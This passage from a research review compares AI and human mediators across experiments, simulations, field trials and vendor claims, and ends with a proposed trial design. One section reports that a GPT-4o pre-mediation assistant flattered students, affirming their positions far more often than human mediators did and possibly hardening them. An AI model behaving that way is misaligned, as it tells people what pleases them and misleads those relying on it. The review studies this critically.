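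These suggestions may have led to better deals, but the evidence is borderline. Hale and Gratch found that the AI's advantage in joint points grew as the parties had more room for trades (p = .056). If the type of mediator made no difference here, a pattern at least this strong would still appear in about one in 18 experiments. The same pattern was significant for the seller's points but not the buyer's. Since a walk-out scores zero, some of the advantage could come from fewer walk-outs in disputes with more room for trades.

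Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points among the issues, which no real mediator knows at the start. The experiment therefore tested how well a mediator uses knowledge of the parties' priorities, which is easier than finding them out. The novices also had a financial reason to use this information, so their 7% suggests that they either didn't see the trades or didn't think it was their place to propose them.

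Mediators also have to do more than find a trade. In the transcript where the talks collapse over an apology, a novice mediator suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a refund, and both sides accepted the idea. The buyer then refused to apologise, and the seller gave up on the talks before the mediator sent another message. A professional would probably have recognised the need to step in after the refusal, and GPT-5 might have too, but the experiment can't show how either would have handled it.

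### Did the AI calm the sellers down?

Hale and Gratch also measured the emotion in the seller's messages just before and after each intervention. An LLM, GPT-4.1, scored each message by dividing a total of 1 among six emotions and a neutral category. The message "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" scored 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral.

Negative emotion, measured as the sum of anger, fear and sadness, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after an AI message and did not change significantly after a human one. Mediators tend to step in when emotions are strong, and strong emotions often subside without help. To allow for this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, which makes it more likely that the AI's messages caused the drop.

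Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after AI messages, but the three groups did not differ clearly on this measure (p = .11).

All of this depends on whether GPT-4.1 can recognise the emotions. To check, Hale and Gratch had 255 people rate a sample of 50 seller messages, with about five people rating each message. They then calculated the correlation between the average human rating and GPT-4.1's, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

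| Emotion | Correlation between LLM and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

The LLM's ratings tracked human ratings of anger moderately well but were almost unrelated to human ratings of sadness and fear, both of which went into the measure of negative emotion. When Hale and Gratch tested the three emotions separately, the differences between the groups fell just short of significance for anger and fear (p = .07 for each) and were far from significant for sadness (p = .56). The significant overall result therefore depends partly on a fear score that the human ratings do not support, though fear may have been too rare in 50 messages for a relation to appear. It seems safe to conclude only that the AI's messages probably reduced the anger sellers expressed by a small amount.

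People can also express less anger without feeling any calmer. If a mediator asks whether you would accept package A or package B, your next message will probably be about the packages. A mediator may be right to change the subject this way, but the sellers could have been just as angry as before, and the walk-out rate did not fall enough to show whether they felt calmer.

The weak match on fear matters beyond this experiment because some AI-led services may rely on software to alert a mediator when a party becomes distressed. An alert based on ratings like these might flag a furious seller but miss a tenant who is afraid of her landlord.

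### What outside readers prefer

In the first of the two studies in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale and colleagues examined when a mediator should intervene. They gave GPT-4 1,782 recorded KODIS disputes, one exchange at a time, and had it score the need for a mediator from 1 to 10 without showing it how each dispute ended. The scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration.

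That ability is useful for a system that has to decide when to speak or when to call a human. But the averages cover whole conversations, including late exchanges in which anyone could see that the talks were failing. Scores in failing disputes rose as the conversation went on, so some of the warning may come too late to help much.

Hale and colleagues then compared GPT-4's interventions with those of human novices. The novices paged through recorded disputes, chose where to step in and wrote a message. They earned a bonus for intervening in disputes that had failed and for staying out of those that had succeeded. Another 106 people each read one dispute with both interventions, without knowing which was which. Of these, 71 preferred GPT-4's and 35 the novice's. The readers also gave GPT-4 higher marks out of 10 for making a resolution more likely (7.4 against 6.3), for timing (7.7 against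 7.0) and for its reasons (7.5 against 6.6).

The raters saw only 20 disputes in total, all chosen because both GPT-4 and the novice had intervened. The comparison therefore leaves out cases in which GPT-4 or the novice was right not to intervene. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* is an earlier publication of the same work, so it does not count as a second result.

The older comparison by Tan and colleagues points the same way, though less strongly than its best-known figures suggest. It used 50 disputes of four messages each. The human and GPT-4o each first picked up to three kinds of intervention from a Canadian government list, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Evaluators preferred the LLM's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and rated them equal in 9. The LLM's choice was therefore better than or equal to the human's in 62% of disputes,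 but the human's was better than or equal to the LLM's in 56%.

GPT-4o had a much bigger lead on wording. Evaluators preferred its message in 60% of the disputes and the human's in 16%. Evaluators marked the humans down for misreading the dispute, pushing a specific solution or assigning blame. In one dispute, a person wants their picture taken off social media, and the other party refuses and makes fun of them. The human mediator told the second party that they must delete the picture because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o proposed posting a different image that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is more diplomatic but treats the person's objection to being mocked as a problem of picking the right picture.

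None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had trained in mediation, and none was a native English speaker. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the LLM an advantage. Hale and colleagues later found a similar preference with other disputes and raters, which supports the basic finding that people reading a dispute from the outside tend to prefer an LLM's intervention to a novice's.

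Whether the parties would agree is less certain. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared human and LLM messages in heated online arguments and found that the LLM messages were much longer and considerably harder to read. The humans asked more questions and more often addressed people directly as "you". An outside rater may admire a thorough, balanced paragraph that an angry person would stop reading halfway through. Recorded disputes can't show how the parties would respond to a mediator's message, so Hale and colleagues went on to collect live ones.

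### Joint statements about politics

In the best-known comparison, the people who disagreed did the judging themselves. Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under the right conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
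2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

To compare it with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words against the human mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings of the AI's and the humans' statements did not differ significantly on how fairly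 they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

A 56% preference is a real but modest advantage, since an amateur with brief training still won 44% of the comparisons. Later writers sometimes misreport the figure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives it as the share of participants who preferred the AI's statements, when it is the share of comparisons in which the AI's statement was preferred. The same paper cites Volpe's criticism that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas cared about. The Model Standards raise a similar concern about mediators who push for settlements.

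The bigger limit is that the members lost nothing by agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age. They had no history with each other, and nobody had to give up a refund or see the others again at a school gate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, say that managing the conversation is outside the system's role and might go to human moderators or other software. The result is therefore good evidence that an LLM can draft common ground from written positions, which is one of a mediator's tasks.

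The 2026 paper mentions one replication, which the same team ran with a representative UK sample. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators.

### Disputes between simulated people

Disputes over a jersey and the voting age are a narrow basis for judging AI mediators. To cover more kinds of dispute, some researchers have LLMs play the parties as well as the mediator. These simulations can suggest where AI mediators have the most trouble, but they can't show whether AI is better than a human mediator, because no human mediates in them.

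*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM mediators on 40 scenarios adapted from real conflicts. It included only scenarios that had ended in impasse all three times they were run without a mediator. Unlike GPT-5 in the jersey experiment, these mediators had to infer the parties' priorities from the conversation.

An LLM judge scored how far the parties agreed, from 0 to 1, in matching runs with and without a mediator. The researchers then calculated how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator had removed:

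Consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) ÷ (1 − score without) × 100

If the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the remaining gap of 0.6, for a gain of 33. The best of the eight mediators averaged 34.4. The weakest averaged 15.7, and in disputes over purchases it left the parties slightly further apart than they would have been without it.

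| Kind of dispute | Average gain for the eight mediators |
|---|---|
| Purchases and other transactions | 41.3 |
| Healthcare | 35.6 |
| Environmental | 25.4 |
| Between businesses | 24.5 |
| Public policy | 22.4 |
| International | 22.2 |
| Legal | 19.0 |
| Within an organisation | 16.6 |

The jersey dispute belongs to the easiest of the eight categories. An AI that does well in that category may do much worse in disputes between colleagues, and none of the categories is specifically about families.

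Yun and colleagues also varied the parties' temperament. Several mediators did as well as usual when both parties were composed, but all of them did worse when both were emotionally reactive. In emotional disputes, interventions worked best early on and then lost their effect, while in cases with a long history or a third party, later interventions helped more. The two mediators that reacted fastest to a drop in agreement were still among the four with the lowest overall gains, because their interventions made little difference.

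One reason to treat the exact figures with care is that the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the parties, judged the results and was one of the eight mediators. The judging seems sound, since its scores correlated at 0.82 with those of two human experts. The judging method in *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of the same kind, reached only 0.37. The two commercial mediators, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are the smaller and cheaper members of their families, so the best current models may well do better. But larger models were not always better mediators, and progress in mathematics or programming may not carry over to mediation.

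Simulated results also depend heavily on how the researchers tell the parties to behave. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built simulations from 330 Chinese civil disputes. Their AI mediator got every party to accept the outcome in 82% of cases. The rate fell to 29% when the researchers told one party to put its own interests first, and to 11% when they told all parties to do so. Buyers therefore learn very little from a service's advertised 80% success rate with simulated clients unless the service also says how stubborn those clients were.

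Chen and colleagues came closest to a comparison with human mediators when they asked legal experts to judge simulated mediations against human versions of 20 cases. The experts rated the two as equally good in most aspects. But real mediation records are confidential, so the human versions were also invented, written by other legal experts from the case descriptions.

Parties who give way easily can make a mediator look effective, so an AI-led service's reports that its cases are going smoothly may mislead. In simulations where the parties were told to put others' interests ahead of their own, 97% of cases ended in agreement, but satisfaction was about 53 out of 100, slightly lower than in the ordinary simulations.

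### Preparing one party

Bergen and Kraus made the only comparison of AI with people described as professional mediators, and it is limited to pre-mediation. They asked 38 students to imagine sharing a home with two others and preparing to negotiate about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with the AI or a human mediator but never went on to negotiate.

The AI consisted of four modules, all running on GPT-4o:

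- A prediction module estimated the student's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate.
- A dialogue module used these estimates to ask questions, moving from building rapport to trade-offs and the roommates' point of view.
- A critic checked each message before the student saw it and could send it back for changes.
- A summary module wrote a report for a human mediator to use later.

| Average rating out of 5 | AI: before | AI: after | Human: before | Human: after |
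|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 | 3.47 | 3.09 | 3.73 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 | 4.07 | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 3.82 |

Trust and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly only among the students with human mediators, who had started lower. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side, which is one of the exercise's main purposes.

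Bergen and Kraus call the results "broadly comparable". That is a fair description, but they compared each group with its own starting point and did not test the groups against each other. With 20 students in one group and 18 in the other, they could have missed a sizeable difference.

The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95. This partly answers the objection that GPT-5 had unrealistic access to the parties' priorities in the jersey dispute, because an LLM may be able to discover much of that information by asking. But the students had little reason to hide their preferences because they had nothing at stake, while a company deciding how much to pay has a strong reason to hide its own.

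The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for human mediators. For example, it told a student who didn't want to dust or vacuum that this was a reasonable preference. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on average on a five-point scale) and less important after talking to a human (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI had made students more attached to their positions. If so, that is a serious fault in a system meant to prepare people to compromise. But students might also rate an issue as more important because the conversation helped them see why they cared about it, and the study doesn't show that the affirmation caused the change.

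The critic rejected only 2.6% of messages, which did almost nothing about the problem. Each affirming message looked acceptable on its own, but there were too many of them. A human who approves an AI's messages one at a time could easily miss the same problem.

In a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the dialogue module to push back on vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. They also added reality testing and made the critic stricter. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate, and the critic objected to 22.2% of messages, so the habit was fairly easy to correct once noticed. But the rise in trust was smaller than in the first study and no longer significant, perhaps because students found the new version less pleasant to talk to. Bergen and Kraus report no importance ratings for this study, so it isn't clear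 whether less affirmation also made the students more flexible.

The paper doesn't report how many human mediators took part or what training they had. If one or two people saw all 18 students, their personal habits could account for much of the human mediators' results. It would be risky to conclude from this study that AI prepares people as well as professionals do.

For many parties, the realistic alternative to preparing with an AI is no preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases. An AI could be worse than a good mediator and still be useful to those parties. Testing this would require a third group that negotiates without preparation, which this study did not have.

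### Text and face-to-face work

The two experiments that tested mediation directly on disputes, by Hale and Gratch and by Hale and colleagues, took place entirely in text. This format suits an LLM and leaves out the voices, faces and silences that an experienced mediator works with in person.

The results apply best to disputes that already happen by text, such as small claims over online purchases, where the alternative to AI is usually an inexperienced mediator or nobody. In those disputes, a supervisor with little training has no good reason to assume they can word a message or spot a trade better than the AI. They may still be able to notice that a party is frightened, which GPT-4.1 showed little sign of doing in its ratings.

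There is no comparable evidence on whether AI or human mediators do better in divorces mediated in person. An AI that speaks and watches faces might do well or badly there, and experienced mediators might be much better than the novices in these experiments, or only slightly. Researchers could start with a cheaper test by giving professional mediators the same text disputes that Hale and Gratch gave to novices. If the professionals brought the impasse rate well below 47%, a service would have good reason to pay for one to supervise its AI.

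## Do mediators get better results with AI than without it?

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns trained mediators to work with or without an LLM and compares the results, whether in court, family, workplace, consumer or peace mediation. Hale and Gratch came fairly close, but none of their groups had a human mediator who could consult the AI. Whether AI improves a mediator's results is therefore an open question, and the relevant evidence is indirect.

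### Trials that have yet to report

The most direct test is a Chinese trial registered in December 2024, *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (Huang, Liu and Tang, 2024). The researchers planned to work with a mediation centre on 5,000 disputes over unpaid loans, typically of less than $10,000. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the mediator would get a report before each session with an AI's estimate of how likely the case was to settle. The AI is trained on past cases and bases its estimate on details such as the size of the loan and how long the borrower has been in default. It doesn't write messages or suggest terms. The trial was due to finish by the end of May 2025, but the registry entry lists no results.

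A higher settlement rate in this trial would be hard to interpret. A mediator who learns that a case has little chance of settling may give up on it early and spend the time on a more promising one. That could produce more settlements overall while some borrowers get less help. Because the computer assigns cases, rather than mediators, to the two groups, the same mediator may handle cases from both, and time saved on one case could go to a case in the comparison group. The trial's main measures are the mediator's time, the number of sessions, the settlement rate and the debt collected. A lender would care about all four, but they don't show whether borrowers thought the process was fair or could afford what they agreed to.

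*AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation* (Seira, 2025) is a registered trial in Mexico City with more than 4,000 dismissed workers, who must try conciliation (a form of mediation) before they can sue. One group gets no extra information, and another watches a two-minute video about the process and their rights. The other two groups watch the video and then get more information, one from a law student and the other from an LLM. The trial will compare how well an LLM and a human prepare one party, and the researchers will also ask conciliators how well prepared each worker seems. The conciliators get no AI. The trial was due to end in February 2026, and its registry entry lists no results.

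Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Better Information Improve the Well-being of Default Borrowers?* describes a less directly relevant trial, which does not use AI. It tests brochures and advice from law students with 2,400 business owners in Mumbai whose debt disputes a court has referred to mediation. Its results are due in 2026.

### What providers claim

Companies that sell AI to mediators report more impressive numbers. NexLaw (2025), for example, says AI-assisted mediations had 30% shorter sessions and 25% higher settlement rates than traditional ones, and attributes these figures to "recent studies". It also cites a survey by LegalFly, another legal AI company, in which 72% of mediators using AI reported faster resolution and more satisfied clients.

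The settlement figure is ambiguous. If 60% of cases settle without AI, a 25% increase could mean that 75% settle with it, or 85% if the company means percentage points. It is also unclear which cases the company is comparing. Mediators who use AI may be busier, better organised or more likely to take simple commercial disputes, and any of these could shorten sessions. The survey covered only people who had already chosen to use AI, so it left out anyone who tried it and stopped.

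Other organisations describe what AI could do for mediators but don't claim to have measured it. Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* lists faster document review and more consistent service as potential benefits for alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which includes mediation and arbitration. SRIBD's *Mediation Model* presents a Chinese system that draws on 140 million public cases to predict a party's chance of success and recommend what to do. A large database may improve the predictions, but that wouldn't show that mediators reach better settlements with them.

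Some programmes handle enough cases to test whether AI improves results. In Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou with a large online retail industry, consumer complaints and reports passed one million in 2025. Hu, Liu and Fang (2026), writing in a Zhejiang newspaper, describe an "AI mediator" there that phones people on behalf of the market regulator. It introduces itself as the mediator's assistant and asks to confirm the details of a complaint. This is intake work, which suits AI well. The number of calls it makes would show how much work it does for the staff, but to learn whether disputes end better, the regulator would have to compare these disputes with similar ones in which a person made the call.

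Saving time is still useful where trained mediators are scarce because, as Westermann and colleagues point out, it could let fewer mediators handle more disputes. A service could reasonably adopt AI for that reason alone if the results stayed the same, but it would need outcome data to know whether they had.

### A prediction sheet in Mexico City's labour court

In the best completed experiment with real disputes, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) gave the parties a statistical prediction. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* describes their work with the Mexico City Labor Court, where most cases involve workers who say their employer dismissed them without the severance pay the law requires.

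Both sides were too optimistic. In the first phase, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, although only one side can win. A model trained on the court's concluded cases gave the workers a 41% chance.

In a randomly chosen half of the cases, everyone at the hearing received a sheet with the model's predictions for that case. The first version gave the probability of each possible outcome and the amount the worker could expect to collect. A trained member of the research team explained the numbers for about five minutes, then asked whether the parties wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with help from a court conciliator. In the second phase, which covered only first hearings, the parties had to request the delay themselves.

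| Cases settled the same day | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, all cases | 6% | about 11% |
| First phase, worker present | 19% | about 35% |
| Second phase, all cases | 16% | about 20% |
| Second phase, worker present | 27% | about 41% |

The increase across all cases was statistically significant in the first phase but narrowly missed even the 10% threshold in the second. With the two phases combined, the prediction led to more settlements when the worker was there to hear it and made almost no difference otherwise. Workers attended only 18% of the time, and their lawyers apparently did not pass the information on. Three and a half years later, cases in which the worker had received the prediction in person were still about 11 percentage points more likely to have settled, so most of the extra settlements would not have happened later without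 the prediction.

Despite earlier worries that AI predictions would anchor the talks, most parties who saw a prediction in this study evidently didn't just agree to the predicted amount. In their group, 29% of settlements were within 25% of that amount, compared with 24% in the group without predictions.

The predictions could also pass on past unfairness. If employers have often avoided paying what they owe, a model trained on those cases will predict a low payment for the next worker. Sadka and colleagues accept this because they aimed to show workers what the court delivers in practice. A mediator who uses such a sheet should be clear that it estimates what a worker is likely to collect, which may be much less than the worker is legally owed.

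In the first phase, the court also asked one group to meet with a conciliator before the hearing. According to *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the sheet and the conciliator each raised same-day settlement by about 5 percentage points. This does not show that software alone did as well as a person, because a human explained the sheet and the parties could then negotiate with a conciliator's help. The researchers also did not test whether conciliators mediated better when they had the sheet.

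The experiment supports giving the parties a realistic forecast in a dispute about money. It is less relevant to separating parents, who will have to deal with each other for years and may be arguing about things no one can predict from court records.

Two of the researchers, Sadka and Woodruff, now plan to include the conciliators. *Scaling Up Information to Expedite Conciliation* (2026) describes their registered trial of about 135,000 cases in several Mexican states, planned for August 2027 to March 2028. In some groups, the conciliator will explain the prediction to both sides at the start of the hearing. This will come much closer to testing AI-assisted mediators, although the tool is still a statistical calculator rather than an LLM.

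### Novices who mediated like an LLM

Hale and colleagues studied human mediators and an LLM in the same disputes, but the mediators never saw the LLM's advice. For the second study in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, they recruited 294 people online for 98 disputes over the basketball jersey. Each dispute had a human buyer, seller and novice mediator.

The novice mediators did not obviously help. They spoke up at least once in about 83% of the disputes, and the parties reached agreement in 81% of those, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent. Chance could easily explain that gap. The mediators also rated their own performance more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

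The researchers then asked whether novices who behaved more like an LLM got better results. They removed each mediator's messages from the transcript and had GPT-4o read the rest one message at a time and decide after each one whether to intervene. They compared its choices with the novice's in two ways.

The first measure compares timing. After each message, count how many times the novice has intervened so far and how many times GPT-4o would have, and take the difference, ignoring the sign. The distance between them is the sum of these differences over the whole dispute:

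Distance = Σ |novice's interventions so far − LLM's interventions so far|

Suppose the novice steps in after message 4 and GPT-4o would have stepped in after message 6. The difference is 1 after messages 4 and 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the distance is 2. If GPT-4o had chosen message 5, the distance would be 1. This measure, called the Earth Mover's Distance, therefore counts a near miss as partial agreement. The researchers reversed its sign so that a higher score means closer agreement.

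The second measure is how often GPT-4o's reason for intervening matched the novice's. At each point where the novice intervened, GPT-4o wrote its own message and chose a reason for it: escalation, impasse, miscommunication or unreasonable demands. The researchers sorted the novice's message into the same categories.

Similarity to GPT-4o in both timing and reasons was associated with better results. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was least like GPT-4o's, 29% (about 14 disputes) ended in impasse, compared with 11% (about 5) in the other half. When the researchers used the full range of scores instead of splitting the disputes in half, the link between timing and impasse fell just short of significance (p = .08). The link between reasons and impasse was significant (p = .013). Parties also tended to feel better about the outcome, the process and the relationship when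 the mediator was more like GPT-4o, though similarity in timing explained at most 12% of the variation in these feelings.

Hale and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when a novice acts more like an LLM. The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit several other explanations, some of which come from how the measures work.

The score partly depends on how short and calm the dispute is, so an easy dispute can produce both a good match and a good result. If the buyer and seller are polite from the start, neither the novice nor GPT-4o will see a reason to intervene. The distance is then 0, a perfect match, and the parties will probably settle. A long and bitter dispute gives the novice and GPT-4o more chances to disagree, and the formula doesn't adjust for length. If GPT-4o would have intervened after message 4 and the novice never does, the distance is 7 in a dispute of 10 messages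 and 17 in one of 20.

A novice's success can also make their decisions resemble GPT-4o's. The researchers deleted the mediator's messages before giving GPT-4o the transcript, but left in the parties' replies. If a novice's message calmed the parties down, GPT-4o would read a calm conversation and, like the novice, call for no further intervention. If the message made things worse, GPT-4o would read a growing argument and call for another intervention, so the two would differ more because the mediation had failed.

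The comparison of reasons has a similar problem. A misunderstanding about what the listing said may be both obvious to anyone who reads the chat and easier to resolve than two incompatible demands. Matching on "miscommunication" would then be associated with agreement regardless of who was mediating. The categories are also so broad that "Please stop insulting each other" and "You are both being childish" would both count as responses to escalation.

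Finally, some novices may have paid more attention than others, which would help them both notice the same trouble as GPT-4o and handle it better. Giving GPT-4o's suggestions to an inattentive person might make up for the difference, or reading them might further distract them from the dispute. Nobody in this study received a suggestion, so it can't show which is more likely. Help can make people do worse, as it did for the consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case.

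A better analysis of these data would compare disputes that looked equally bad just before the mediator's first message. If novices whose first step matched GPT-4o's still did better, there would be stronger evidence of a useful skill, though 98 disputes are probably too few for this comparison.

### AI help in other tense conversations

In experiments on customer support, emotional support and political argument, people could see an AI's suggestions and decide what to do with them. This is closer to how mediators would use AI, although none of the experiments involved a neutral third party.

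The largest of these studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and privately suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Private live suggestions in mediation work the same way. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

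Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most, in both speed and quality. In a 2023 version of the paper, they resolved 34% more issues per hour. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the assistant spreads the habits of the best agents, because the company had trained it on their conversations. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often.

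The company introduced the assistant gradually instead of randomly assigning agents to it, so the result depends on comparing agents who already had it with similar agents who didn't yet. With so many agents, that comparison is fairly convincing. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit would carry over to mediation. A support agent usually has one customer to satisfy and a problem with a known solution, whereas a mediator's reply that comforts one party may look like favouritism to the other. Mediation also has no clear equivalent of "issues resolved per hour", because slowing down may be the best thing a mediator can do.

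The results suggest that volunteers and new mediators would gain more from AI suggestions than experienced ones, and that a service should check whether its best mediators get worse with them. They also raise the question of whose conversations the AI should learn from, since a system trained on evaluative mediators would presumably pass on their habits to facilitative ones.

Emotional support is closer to mediation in tone. In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online support network, to write replies with or without an AI system called HAILEY. HAILEY suggested additions and replacements, such as an acknowledgement of how hard a situation must be, and the volunteer decided whether to use them. Replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6%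 higher for empathy. Among volunteers who said they found it difficult to give support, the increase was 38.9%.

These percentages come from an automated score of how much empathy the text expressed. People who compared the replies also preferred those written with HAILEY more often than those written without it, but by a narrower margin than the scores might suggest. The volunteers replied to existing posts outside the live network, so nobody in distress wrote back. The experiment therefore can't show whether people felt better or whether a volunteer who had used HAILEY could continue the conversation.

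For a mediator, more empathy is useful only if both parties can accept it. "It must be awful to be treated like that" might be a kind reply to one distressed person, but a mediator who says it in a joint session accepts one party's account of what the other did. The AI would need to suggest wording that recognises the feeling without endorsing the accusation, a problem HAILEY's volunteers did not have to solve. Such help seems safest in a caucus, although even there a party can come away thinking the mediator is on their side.

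Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, studied real arguments by pairing 1,574 Americans with opposing views on gun control for online chats. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested ways to reword a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the other person's point, validated their feelings or made the message more polite. The sender could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original.

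The assistant led people to rate the conversation more highly and made them more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. It did not shift their opinions on gun policy, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that AI will use politeness to push people towards a position.

However, this assistant helps a disputant, as the first feature of Westermann and colleagues' LLMediator does. A mediator could offer it to both parties, but the study doesn't test whether a mediator would write better messages with it. The stakes were also lower than in most mediations, because two strangers discussing gun control don't have to settle anything, as two parents do when they decide who collects their son on Friday. A better conversation may make that decision easier, and transformative mediators would value it in itself, but the experiment can't measure the effect on agreements because its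 participants had no decision to make.

In both studies that broke down gains by skill or difficulty, the people who struggled most gained most. Mediators who struggle most would probably also gain most, at least with wording. This is less clear for judgement, since a novice who can't tell when a party is frightened may also be unable to tell when an AI suggestion is wrong.

### A trial that would answer the question

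A useful trial would randomly assign real disputes to three groups.

| Group | Who handles the dispute |
|---|---|
| Mediator alone | A trained mediator without AI |
| Mediator with AI | A trained mediator who gets private suggestions from an LLM |
| AI alone | An LLM, with a person who steps in only to protect someone's safety |

Comparing mediators working alone with mediators using AI would test for augmentation, and adding a group in which AI mediates alone would test for synergy. If ethics or court rules exclude AI-led mediation in some disputes, the first comparison would still show whether AI helps the mediator.

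Text-based disputes over consumer purchases or deposits would be the easiest place to start. A second trial could cover communication between separated parents, after screening for violence. Mediators in both human groups should have the same amount of training, with the AI group practising with the LLM and the other without it. Otherwise any improvement might come from extra practice. The researchers should also keep the LLM's version and instructions the same throughout, and log every suggestion and what the mediator did with it.

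The main measure could be the impasse rate, alongside joint gains. To check for pressure to settle, the researchers should also ask each party privately how fair the process was and whether they felt free to refuse. Experienced mediators who don't know which group a case came from could check a sample of transcripts for missed threats, leaked confidences and biased messages. The trial should also record the mediator's total working time, including time spent reading the AI's suggestions, because a shorter session may come with longer preparation.

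Follow-up at six and twelve months would show whether the parties had kept to the agreement, changed it or gone to court. The share of all disputes that have an agreement still in force after a year is a fairer measure than the share of settled disputes that do. If AI help persuades some reluctant parties to sign, their agreements may be the most likely to fail. A comparison of settled disputes alone could then make the AI group look worse even if it produced more lasting agreements.

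The required size depends on how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 50% of disputes end in impasse with a mediator alone and AI help reduces this to 40%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of disputes in each group:

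n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.4:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

Each group therefore needs about 385 disputes, or 1,155 in total. If the true improvement were from 50% to 45%, each group would need about 1,560. The difference between a mediator with AI and AI alone may well be that small, so a trial of 1,155 disputes could establish augmentation but leave synergy uncertain.

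The calculation also assumes that each dispute is independent, which isn't true when one mediator handles many of them. The researchers could have every mediator work with AI on some disputes and without it on others, but mediators might then learn good questions from the AI and use them in their unaided cases. That would make the AI look less useful than it is. The alternative is to assign each mediator to one group. This needs more disputes, because a few unusually good mediators in one group could distort its results. The number goes up by the following factor:

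1 + (disputes per mediator − 1) × share of variation due to the mediator

If each mediator handles 20 disputes and differences between mediators account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as large as it would be if mediators did not differ. Each group with human mediators then needs about 750 disputes and 38 mediators. The 5% is an assumption, but a small pilot could estimate it.

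Sadka and Woodruff's plan shows how much this can matter. They will assign whole days to each group, and expect to be able to detect a change of about 2 percentage points from a settlement rate of 47%. If all the cases were independent, the formula above would call for roughly 9,800 in each group, but they plan to have 33,750.

A trial of this size would be enough to measure the average benefit, but testing whether novices gain more than experts would take far more cases. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference between two groups' benefits takes about four times as many cases as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. A service deciding whether to give AI to its experienced mediators would do better to run the trial with only those mediators.

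Finding enough disputes should be possible. The Mexican conciliation centres in Sadka and Woodruff's plan together expect about 750 requests a day, so a few days' cases would fill all three groups. Recruiting about 76 trained mediators and getting the parties' consent to follow-up would probably take much longer.

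## When does human supervision improve on the AI's work?

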